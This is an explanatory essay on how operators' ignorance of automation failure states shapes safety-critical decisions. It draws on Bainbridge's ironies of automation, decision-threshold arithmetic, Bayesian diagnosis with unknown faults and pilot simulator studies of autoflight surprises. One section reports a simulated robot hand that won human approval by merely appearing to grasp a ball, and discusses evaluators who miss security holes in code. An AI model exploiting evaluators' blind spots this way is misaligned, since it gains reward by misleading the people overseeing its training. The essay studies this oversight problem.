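# How Operators' Ignorance of Machine Failure States Affects Safety-Critical Decisions

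## What an operator has to know about how a machine fails

In a chemical plant, an automatic controller keeps the liquid in a tank at a set level by opening and closing an inlet valve. An operator watches the level on a screen, along with many other readings, and can leave the controller alone, change its target, or switch it off and work the valve by hand. If the tank leaks, the controller opens the valve a little further to make up the loss, and the level on the screen does not change. An operator who has never considered that the controller could mask a leak will reasonably conclude from the steady reading that nothing is wrong.

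Pilots flying on autopilot, drivers using a lane-keeping system and doctors reading a computer's diagnosis all have to decide when to accept what the machine does and when to overrule it. Their decisions depend on how they believe the machine can fail. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, began to work seriously on this problem after a run of aircraft accidents in the late 1970s and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts how managers, designers and regulators called after Three Mile Island for human operators to be removed from such systems. Researchers replied that this would make matters worse.

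An *operator* is the person who supervises an automated system, or takes advice from one, and can accept, correct or overrule it. In *supervisory control*, a computer runs the process from second to second while a person sets its goals, monitors it and occasionally steps in. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) describes the purpose of this monitoring as detecting, diagnosing and compensating for failures. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output or leaving the machine in control. An operator who is short of time may rely on a machine without trusting it much.

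A *failure state* is a condition in which the machine's output or action is wrong or unsafe for the situation, whether or not any part of the machine has broken. The tank controller enters one when the leak begins, because it is pouring more liquid into a leaking tank, even though its wiring and software work as designed. Many machines also have *modes*, settings that determine how they respond to inputs and conditions. A response that is right in one phase of work can therefore be dangerous in another. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a fatal accident in which the automatic throttle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 wrongly entered the mode for the flare, the last moments before touchdown, and reduced engine power.

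The operator's *mental model* is a set of working beliefs about what the machine does, when and why. Rouse and Morris define mental models by their use. People use them to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. Rouse and Morris admit that this definition comes close to plain "knowledge", and they warn that researchers can only infer a model from behaviour. Some definitions did not include failure at first. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes how the training firm began by defining a mental model as an understanding of how something works. After a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, the firm added how the system fails, the workarounds people use, and the points that confuse them. Eight people in one industry is thin evidence for a general theory, but the addition is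 hard to dispute. A *knowledge gap* is a difference between how the machine can fail and how the operator believes it can fail.

### Four kinds of gap

Operators can be ignorant of a failure state in at least four ways.

1. The operator does not know that the failure state exists. Boeing did not draw pilots' attention to MCAS, new software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor failed.
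2. The operator knows that it exists but not which conditions bring it about. A driver has heard of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, but cannot tell which stretch of road will set it off.
3. The operator knows both of these things but cannot see that the failure is happening. A plant operator knows all about leaks, and the controller holds the level steady through one.
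4. The operator sees the failure but does not know its consequences or the remedy. A crew recognises a malfunction and cannot judge when to stop troubleshooting and plan a landing elsewhere.

The distinctions matter because each gap in an operator's knowledge needs a different remedy. A manual can tell pilots that a failure state exists, but an operator whose instruments don't show its onset needs a different display or an alarm. The conditions that lead to failure are harder still to write down when the machine has learned its behaviour from data, since its designers may not have a list of them either. Experiments on the error boundary, which separates the inputs a machine gets right from those it gets wrong, test how far people can learn it from experience.

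Evidence that operators have trouble with remedies comes from *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The researchers read 20 pilot reports from a public safety database and the official reports on five accidents. Pilots had difficulty recognising, diagnosing and managing problems, although in several cases they used checklists successfully. In the accidents, experienced crews made well-timed and well-reasoned decisions, and time pressure may have made responses worse. The study's FAA sponsors chose the five accidents, and the researchers describe their inferences as somewhat speculative, so the study shows the kinds of difficulty pilots meet but cannot measure how common each is.

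An operator can also have the right knowledge and fail to use it. *Perspectives on Human Error*, a survey of research on why skilled people go wrong, distinguishes "buggy" knowledge, which is false or incomplete, from inert knowledge, which a person recalls in one setting but not in another. Accident investigators often find that the people involved knew the relevant fact but saw its importance only afterwards. A pilot might therefore pass a written test and still fail to recall the same knowledge in the cockpit. The survey also describes oversimplification, such as treating a changing process as static or tightly connected parts as separate. Simplified beliefs are often useful, because under time pressure a quick rule can produce more correct choices than a thorough analysis, but they do harm when the operator does not know where the rule stops working.

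### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that better automation can widen these gaps, even if it leaves fewer failures to know about. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who think the operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the person an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. These include watching the automatic system and taking over when it cannot handle a situation. The operator therefore has to deal with the rare, hard cases without the ordinary work through which people used to learn how the plant behaves.

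An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may take over as a novice. Lack of practice also makes a failure harder to diagnose, because when the readings start to swing, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last correction was too large. This difficulty arises when something is probably wrong already and the plant needs unusual handling.

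Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and in Bainbridge's view they develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing whether it worked. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must take over from an automatic system in a hurry doesn't have time to do this.

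Asking operators to watch more closely does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator can judge whether its decisions look acceptable but cannot check in real time that it is following its rules.

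Simulators can give operators practice with rare failures, but only those the trainer knows about. Bainbridge therefore wanted training in general problem-solving strategies, a short period of hands-on control in each shift where possible, and automatic systems that fail obviously rather than degrade gradually. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

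Bainbridge's short paper argued from other people's experiments, and those experiments do not all support the same conclusion. In a 1982 study by Kessel and Wickens, which Rouse and Morris describe, some people trained by controlling a system by hand and others by monitoring an automatic controller. Those with manual training were clearly better at monitoring afterwards, even though they no longer had the feel of the control stick to guide them. Bainbridge also cited work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. That second result limits any general case against automation, but it does not affect her point about learning because it measured performance while the automation worked.

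The argument has lasted. Strauch, who retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged in 2017 that the issues were still unresolved. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied the idea to the discipline of human factors itself. Its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can also worsen the problems they are meant to reduce.

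### What counts as an automation failure

Specialists disagree about whether a controller like the one on the leaking tank has failed, and they debated such cases in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2024. The debate began with Skraaning and Jamieson's article *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023). According to Cooke's summary in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, they argued that a definition of automation failure is too narrow if it counts only failures of the automation itself and too broad if it counts every human misconception about it. Their taxonomy divides failures caused by automation into three categories. An elementary failure is the breakdown of an isolated component. A systemic failure arises from the interplay of equipment, logic and functions, as when automation works as designed on false data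 from a failed part. The third category covers breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation. The taxonomy treats human and organisational slips separately.

That last decision affects how knowledge gaps are classified, because Skraaning and Jamieson count operators who do not know the automation, because their training was inadequate, among the slips. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, objects that such unfamiliarity may come from an interface that prevents people from learning on the job. Cooke similarly argues that a poor mental model can result from the automation's own design, citing Tesla's "Autopilot", or from training that cannot keep up with software updates. The examples are persuasive, and if Chiou and Cooke are right, an operator's ignorance often stems partly from the machine and the way its maker introduced it.

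Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, focuses on what the automation shows the crew rather than on the automation itself. An interface should show the automation's state and targets, its limits in reaching them, whether it is near an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether its behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances, and how to intervene. Much of this would help a crew anticipate, notice or handle a failure. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) had already made this diagnosis. It opens with the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, which killed 264 people after the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions, and presents the crash as a breakdown of the interface between them. But a better display can only show what someone thought to measure, so Mumaw's remedy is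 weakest against failures that nobody foresaw.

Chiou worries mainly about how labels direct blame after an accident. The term "automation failure" leads investigators to examine the technology and its testing, while "human performance challenges" leads them to examine the operator and the operator's training. Neither label directs them to the organisation that bought the equipment or the agency that oversaw it. In her hospital example, each monitoring device on a ward may meet its own exacting standard, yet together the devices can sound so many alarms that staff stop responding. Chiou still thinks a taxonomy is useful as a checklist for testing, provided one event can belong to several categories. Some events plainly need more than one category. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that on Qantas flight 72, data was sent under the wrong label and a weakness in the algorithm's design let the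 errors through.

Operators' own labels for a machine affect how they respond when it fails. Cooke reports an experiment with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft in which a confederate played an autonomous team member and made deliberate mistakes. When a display failed, the two human members passed each other the missing information. When the supposed autonomous teammate failed, they badgered it or gave up on the target, and some decided the fault must be their own because the artificial intelligence ought to know better.

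When an operator must decide whether to overrule a machine, there are good reasons to count it as failing if it works as designed but wrongly for the situation. The operator faces the same choice whether a sensor has cracked or a designer failed to imagine the circumstances, and often has no time to find out which. Van Paassen and colleagues add that operators are there at least partly to handle cases designers did not foresee. A definition confined to broken parts would leave out much of the reason for having an operator. It would also exclude what the cockpit door did on the Boeing 737 MAX whose door plug failed in flight. A device opened the door when cabin pressure fell, as its designers intended, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

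Even the broad definition excludes a pilot's misunderstanding of an autopilot that is flying correctly. The pilot has a knowledge gap, but the autopilot is not in a failure state. The term also does not establish who is at fault. The steady reading on the leaking tank may be the fault of a designer who never had the controller compare inflow with outflow, or of a manager who put off an inspection.

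## How not knowing a failure state changes a decision

Accepting a machine's output is a gamble. It brings a gain G if the machine is right and a loss L if it is wrong. Overruling has a value V of its own, which might be the average result of doing the job by hand or the cost of a safe fallback, such as breaking off a landing. If the operator puts the chance that the machine is right at p, accepting is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L on average. Accepting beats overruling when this exceeds V, which means:

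p > (L + V) / (G + L)

Suppose that accepting the machine's output gains 1 if the output is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, while overruling it gains 0. The operator should then accept only if the chance that the machine is right exceeds 0.8. A machine that is right three times in four falls below this threshold, so the operator should overrule it.

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's rule, which is to treat if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H is the harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat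 at any probability above 10%. Substituting G − V for B and L + V for H gives the formula above.

The value of overruling a machine depends on the operator's skill and the effort it takes. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues score a correct decision as 1 and a mistake as −β, and subtract λ for the effort of working out the answer alone. An operator who is right with probability a should then accept the machine's answer when its probability of being right is at least a − λ/(1 + β). If β is 4, λ is 0.5 and the operator is right 90% of the time, overruling is worth 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0, and the threshold is 0.8. This operator does better to accept the answer of a machine that is right 85% of the time, although working it out alone would produce fewer mistakes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) treats this as a built-in conflict, since people defer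 because "the effort to override is not worth the marginal gain". An employer who cares only about mistakes would call this deference over-reliance.

The operator has to estimate p from what they believe about the machine. *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from human interventions, models people as intervening when their own action looks considerably better than the one they expect from the robot. For example, a person watching a robot move quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter has to step in before seeing what the robot does next. If they wrongly expect the robot to stop, they will not intervene.

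### What it is worth to know the error boundary

Suppose a machine is right in 90% of cases and wrong in the other 10%, and a person could learn to recognise the failing cases. With the same payoffs (1, −4 and 0), operators would earn different amounts from it.

| Operator | What the operator accepts | Average payoff per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the machine is 90% accurate | Everything | 0.9 − (0.1 × 4) = 0.5 |
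| Knows the error boundary | The 90% of cases that are right | 0.9 |
| Overrules too broadly (30% of cases, including all the failures) | 70% of cases, all of them right | 0.7 |
| Recognises only half the failures | 95% of cases, including 5% that are wrong | 0.9 − (0.05 × 4) = 0.7 |
| Overrules the wrong tenth | 90% of cases, including all the failures | 0.8 − (0.1 × 4) = 0.4 |

An operator who knows only the machine's average accuracy cannot tell one case from another, so for them the chance that the machine is right is 0.9 every time. That is above the threshold, so their best available policy is to accept every time. This still yields 0.4 less per decision than knowing the boundary would. An operator with a false idea of the boundary does worse than one with no idea of it.

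Of the two operators who earn 0.7, the cautious one needlessly overrules the machine in 20% of cases and loses 1 each time. The other misses a failure in 5% of cases and loses 4 each time, so their total losses are equal. If the loss from a missed failure rises to 10, the cautious operator still earns 0.7, but the other, who misses half the failures, earns only 0.4. When missed failures do enough harm, a crude rule that covers every failure can therefore beat a precise one that leaves some out.

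If the machine's accuracy is only 75%, with the failures still in a recognisable group, the operator who knows only the average should overrule it every time, because 0.75 is below the threshold, and so earns 0. The operator who knows the boundary earns 0.75. Ignorance of the boundary, which led to misuse of the better machine, leads to disuse of this one. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, would fix neither problem.

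Knowing the boundary is worth the failure rate times the loss when the machine's accuracy is above the threshold, and the share of cases it gets right when its accuracy is below. With these payoffs, the knowledge is worth most at an accuracy of 80%, where the average gives no reason to prefer either choice. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the benefit shrinks to 0.04 per decision. But if the loss from a failure is 1,000, the knowledge is still worth 0.1 per decision for a machine that fails once in ten thousand cases, which is one reason people in aviation care about very rare failures.

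Where a machine makes its mistakes can also matter more than how many it makes. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the payoff of a simulated human–machine team instead of the machine's own accuracy. Mistakes on cases the person would check anyway do little harm, so the training could allow more of them in exchange for better answers on cases the person would accept. On one artificial dataset, a linear classifier became 16.5 percentage points less accurate, but the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On hospital mortality records the payoff fell from 0.8 to 0.765, so the method is not reliable, but the artificial case shows that the most accurate machine is not always the best one to supervise.

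*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives experimenters a way to separate two kinds of shortfall when people use a machine. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the machine. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who must accept equally often but picks the best cases to accept. The person's shortfall against this ideal is *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker's own shortfall from being held to that rate is *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting too often or too seldom.

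If overruling the machine is treated as the operator giving their own answer, an operator who overrules the right number of cases, one in ten, but picks the wrong ones has exactly the right level of reliance and only discrimination loss. An operator who knows only the machine's average accuracy accepts every answer. The measure counts that operator's whole shortfall as over-reliance, even though it comes from not knowing which cases fail. The measure describes behaviour well, but an experimenter still has to find out what the operator believed before choosing a remedy.

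### A fault that is missing from the list

Once an operator decides that something is wrong, they have to work out what it is. Curry and Gai argued in 1976, according to a review by MITRE, a US research organisation, that operators whose mental model does not match the system can make errors at every stage, from detection to correction. In diagnosis, the mismatch can be that the operator has never considered the fault.

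Suppose an operator knows of two faults and, before looking at the symptoms, puts the chance of fault A at 0.7 and of fault B at 0.3. The symptoms are unusual under either fault. Fault A would produce them with probability 0.05 and fault B with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the symptoms under that fault, then scales the results to add up to 1. The products are 0.035 for A and 0.003 for B, so after scaling, the operator is 92% sure of A.

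Now admit a third fault, C, with a starting probability of only 0.1, and scale the other two down to make room.

| Fault | Starting probability | Probability of the symptoms | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 | 25% |
| B | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 72% |

Suppose the remedy for A gains 1 when A is the fault and loses 4 when it is not, so it is worth applying only if the probability of A is above 80%. Two operators see the same symptoms and both reason correctly. The operator with two possible faults in mind puts the probability of A at 92% and applies the remedy, while the operator with three in mind puts it below 80% and does not.

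The first operator had a warning that the list of faults might be incomplete, because symptoms like these would occur less than 4% of the time if A and B were the only possible faults. This information is lost when Bayes' rule scales the results, since only the ratio between the faults matters. If the symptoms had been ten times as likely under both faults, the answer would still have been 92%. To use the warning, the operator has to ask, separately from the calculation, whether the list is complete.

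More evidence of the same sort makes things worse. Suppose a second, independent set of readings has the same probabilities as the first. An operator who gives C no chance becomes 98% sure of A. An operator who starts by giving C a 1% chance raises it to 19% after the first set and 82% after the second. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) makes the general point that a Bayesian agent's beliefs can never go beyond the possibilities it started with. A fault that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however strong the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. A pilot whom Boeing had not told about MCAS on the 737 MAX could not have given it any probability.

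People do not always follow this rule. Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, gave participants a story about stolen jewellery and asked them to rate how likely each character was to be the thief. The victim's husband and son were beyond suspicion. When participants learned of a strong motive, in 20% of cases they went from zero to high confidence in one step. The researchers explain this with a model based on the mathematics of quantum mechanics. A simpler explanation is that a zero on a questionnaire often means "not worth considering" and that people reconsider when given a reason.

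Either way, the result offers limited reassurance about machines, because the story had named every suspect, and an operator cannot go back to a failure state they never knew about. The operator could sensibly reserve some probability for "something else", but as Basieva and colleagues point out, this does not create the missing option. The operator still cannot say how likely the symptoms would be under an unspecified fault, or what to do about it.

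### Decision processes with unawareness

Each of these examples involves a single decision. Operators usually make a series of decisions, each changing the situation for the next, and can learn as they go. The usual mathematical model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. For the leaking tank, the states would include "sound" and "leaking", and the actions would include leaving the controller alone and working the valve by hand. Ordinary versions of the model assume that the decision-maker knows every state and every action.

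Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) drop this assumption in *MDPs with Unawareness*. Their decision-maker initially knows only some of the actions and can perform only those. One extra action, "explore", leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a hidden action. The chance of a discovery can vary with the number of tries. For example, it rises as someone searches for the power button on a new phone, because fewer places remain, and falls as someone searches for a mathematical proof that may not exist.

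If these chances add up to infinity over an endless series of tries, the researchers' algorithm lets the decision-maker learn to do nearly as well as someone who knew everything from the start, although this may take exponentially long when the sum grows very slowly. If the sum is finite and no single try is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee that result.

In their example, the chance of discovery is 1/4 on the first try, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The probability of having found the hidden action after t tries is t / (2(t + 1)). This is 25% after one try and 45% after ten, and it never reaches 50%, even if the decision-maker knows that exactly one better action exists and how valuable it would be. By contrast, with a constant 10% chance per try, 44 tries leave about a 1% risk of missing it.

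A hidden action corresponds to a remedy that the operator does not know about, such as a switch that disconnects a faulty system. The model fits less well when the operator does not know about the failure itself. Halpern and colleagues treat unknown states as a minor difficulty because a decision-maker who reaches a new state can carry on from there with standard methods. This assumes that the decision-maker can tell the state is new, but the operator of the leaking tank is in a new state and sees the same steady level as before.

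The model also excludes anyone who is unaware of being unaware, since such a person will ignore the missing actions. An operator who doesn't suspect that a failure state exists is in this position and has no reason to explore. The model judges a strategy by its average reward over a long run, so early mistakes count for little. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) applies the approach to a humanoid robot learning to walk. Averaging this way suits a robot that can fall over and try again, but not a crew with a failing aircraft, who cannot make dozens of attempts.

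Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, come closer to the operator's problem because their decision-maker can be unaware of facts about the world as well as of actions. They give the example of prescribing a drug without knowing that a newly discovered genetic trait makes it harmful to some patients. The decision-maker cannot observe a factor without knowing that it exists, so two patients who look identical may respond differently. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know what triggers phantom braking sees the car brake on one trip and not on the next for no visible reason.

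In this model, an expert names a better action than the one just taken if the results are poor enough and some time has passed since the last advice. Further advice can reveal the missing factor. The decision-maker is then certain to approach the best possible behaviour eventually, but this guarantee requires an expert who knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake. A manufacturer can come close to being such an expert for failures it has already found, but there may be no expert to consult about a failure that the designers did not foresee.

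### What an evaluator believes an AI has done

People also judge machines after they have acted. Developers train many AI systems on human ratings of what the systems do, and an evaluator who misunderstands what a system did will reward the wrong behaviour. In one early case, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose correcting for such errors by modelling what the evaluator believes the system did.

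The model describes a behaviour by its features, each present to some degree. Each feature has a weight for how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it. The behaviour's true value is the sum of each feature's actual degree times its weight. The evaluator's rating is calculated the same way, but with the degrees the evaluator believes are present. Because the weights are the same, any difference between the rating and the true value comes from the evaluator's beliefs.

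One of their examples concerns computer code. Suppose, for illustration, that valid code is worth 1 to the evaluator and a security hole is worth −5. Valid code with a hole is then actually worth −4, but an evaluator who misses the hole rates it 1. If the evaluator sees no holes in four blocks of code, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator minds security holes. A system trained on those ratings could even learn to assign holes a positive value.

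The problem disappears if the evaluator also rates another block and spots the hole in it. That block gets −4 and the earlier block, which seemed merely valid, gets 1, so a hole must be worth −5. Anyone who knows that the evaluator missed the hole in the earlier block can then correct its rating from 1 to −4, which keeps the mistake from spoiling the training.

Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. The ratings are enough if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples together cover every combination of features that can actually occur. The evaluator must therefore sometimes believe that each bad feature is present. As with a fault of probability zero, the modeller cannot learn from the ratings how the evaluator values a failure that the evaluator never recognises, unless the modeller already knows something else about the evaluator's values.

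The model does not require the evaluator to reason well, which is an advantage over the Bayesian account of diagnosis. But it makes the strong assumptions that the value of behaviour is a simple sum over features, that the evaluator reports ratings accurately, and that the modeller knows what the evaluator believes about each example. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can know these beliefs exactly. They show that a richer model of the beliefs can replace the true one under certain conditions, and suggest building it from a large AI model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They have not tested this, and they call part of it speculative.

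An operator, unlike an evaluator, must act at once, so correction in later training comes too late for the current decision. That correction also depends on someone else knowing what the operator missed. Analysts formally compare a model of the machine with a model of the operator to try to find these gaps in the operator's knowledge before anyone uses the machine.

### How operators depart from the threshold rule

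Djulbegovic and colleagues tested the medical version of the threshold rule on 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians. They read about patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia, and said whether they would treat them. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the rule predicts. But a version of the rule that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the pure expected-value version, even though the researchers had told them at what probability treatment was justified. The study was small, used written cases and involved no machine. If operators behave similarly, one who would regret a crash far more than a needless delay will demand more certainty before proceeding than the payoffs alone would justify.

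Limited time and mental capacity also affect the decision. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, a review aimed at aviation, describe Herbert Simon's idea of *satisficing*, in which a person with limited information takes the first option that is good enough. An operator who diagnoses this way may stop at fault A because it explains the symptoms well enough, and never consider fault C, even if they learned about it in training. That would be the inert knowledge described in *Perspectives on Human Error*, and adding faults to the manual would not fix it.

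*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses expected value to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The calculation requires the probability of the failure, the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, and the positive or negative value of each outcome. Designers cannot supply these figures for a failure state they have not thought of.

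Bansal and colleagues assume that a person who takes over is equally accurate in every case. Bainbridge's point about hard cases and lost practice gives reason to doubt this. In the example of the machine that is right 90% of the time, suppose that overruling it in the failing cases scores −2 instead of 0. An operator who knows exactly which cases those are then scores 0.9 − (0.1 × 2) = 0.7, no more than a well-practised operator who misses half of them.

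## Automation surprise: what pilots did not know about their autoflight systems

A modern airliner's *autoflight system* combines an autopilot, which steers the aircraft; an autothrottle, which sets engine power; and a flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route and can direct the other two. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring such equipment. An *automation surprise* occurs when a pilot discovers that the system is doing something unexpected. These surprises are useful evidence of gaps in the knowledge of trained professionals.

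### How a surprise develops

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reconstruct the steps that led to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose, and the system does not apply any altitude limits the crew has programmed. A pilot could select this mode directly, but it also came on if the pilot dialled in a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot dialled in a lower altitude within that range, and the engines went to idle. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was that close. Someone who does not expect a mode change has little reason to check the mode display, and the crew discovered the change only ten seconds before impact, too late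 to recover with the engines at idle.

Less serious surprises develop in much the same way. The system changes mode without a command from the crew, perhaps because the aircraft has reached a target altitude or because a protective function has activated to prevent an unsafe speed. The only sign may be a few letters on a display. Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that pilots miss 30–40% of these changes, even though a green box briefly appears around the new mode. The crew will not be looking for a change that their mental model does not include. The aircraft then follows the new mode, and the crew notice when its height, speed or course looks wrong.

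Designers can make this more likely. Wang and Pinto list inconsistent behaviour as a common design flaw, where automation behaves the same way in all but one or two of its modes. A pilot who has learned the general rule will apply it to the exceptions too.

Psychologists first studied mode errors on simple devices such as word processors, which did nothing until the user pressed a key, so a user who had lost track of the mode found out at the next keystroke. An autoflight system can carry out a long series of actions by itself, so a wrong setting may have no visible effect for some time, and the pilot's mistake may be failing to step in. Sarter and Woods point out that weak feedback also prevents pilots from correcting their beliefs about the automation, because they cannot see what it did.

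*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) analysed 234 surprises that US airline pilots had reported to a safety database in 2012. In 64%, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Only ten involved an unexpected mode change alone. More than half occurred during arrival and approach, when pilots are busiest.

The pilots had often caused the trouble without knowing it. Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases, and in 66% of these it was a pilot's action. About half of those pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. In a typical case, a controller changed the route, the pilot entered the change incorrectly into the flight management system, and the aircraft later turned the wrong way. The automation was doing what the pilot had programmed, so a pilot who blamed the machine would have looked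 for the fault in the wrong place.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* describes automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation, and reports the same patterns among physicians who use computer-based equipment in critical care. On this view, fixing confusing modes one at a time will not be enough.

### Sarter and Woods's simulator study

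Some situations seldom arise on ordinary flights, so pilots can go years without discovering gaps in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods designed a flight to expose such gaps. They first collected accounts of surprises from airline pilots and watched others train for their first computerised cockpit. Then they asked 20 airline pilots to fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for that aircraft. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and asked the pilot questions during quiet periods.

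Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, setting up a landing approach or flying a holding pattern. More than 14 showed deficiencies in each of seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual events or required them to predict what the automation would do.

One of the seven was abandoning a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. As the aircraft starts down the runway, the autothrottle pushes the throttle levers forward to take-off power, and it keeps doing so until 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots and lets go, they move forward again unless the pilot has also disconnected the autothrottle. From 64 knots the levers stay where the pilot puts them, so the usual drill of throttles back, reverse thrust and brakes is enough at 70 knots but not at 40.

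Just before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen described the usual drill but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of the 16 knew about this step but recalled it only when the researchers asked about it directly. The other 13 did not understand what the autothrottle would do. Four pilots included the step without prompting, but only three of them knew why it was needed. The fourth thought it was merely standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

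Pilots had similar trouble with other parts of the flight:

- Two indications during the take-off roll tell the pilot whether the autothrottle is driving the levers or has released them. Five pilots expected to see both, 12 mentioned only one, and three could not predict any.
- The go-around mode, which pilots use to break off a landing, becomes available below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this height. Eight knew only that the mode depended on height.
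- Once the aircraft has locked on to the landing beams, a pilot can leave the automatic approach mode in three ways. Three pilots could name all of them, and seven knew none. Six thought that pressing the approach button again would work, which it does not.
- The simulator cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display from which the indications had disappeared.

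A pilot might need to leave the approach mode at once because a controller has seen another aircraft in the way, and would have no time to try buttons that don't work. Sarter and Woods put the number of pilots who proposed a useless method at seven in their results but 14 in their discussion. Their percentages for the lost landing signal also fit 13 pilots better than 20. Neither problem affects the main finding, but the exact figures for these two tasks may be unreliable.

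The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. The first was to say what would happen if the pilot commanded too steep a climb. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew that the system would switch modes to protect the airspeed, but none of the six trainees did. The second was to program a temporary descent to avoid other traffic, which all the experienced pilots could do and five of the six trainees could not. The third was to follow a line leading away from a radio beacon using the stored route. The system can only fly towards a point, so the pilot has to create one further along the line. All six trainees and half of the experienced pilots had difficulty with this.

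Experienced pilots were also better at choosing a mode to suit the circumstances. Near the ground they used simple modes that they could set quickly, and at high altitude, where they had time, most preferred to program the computer. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would follow a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots who did this were treating the system like a colleague who would understand that a new target should be followed.

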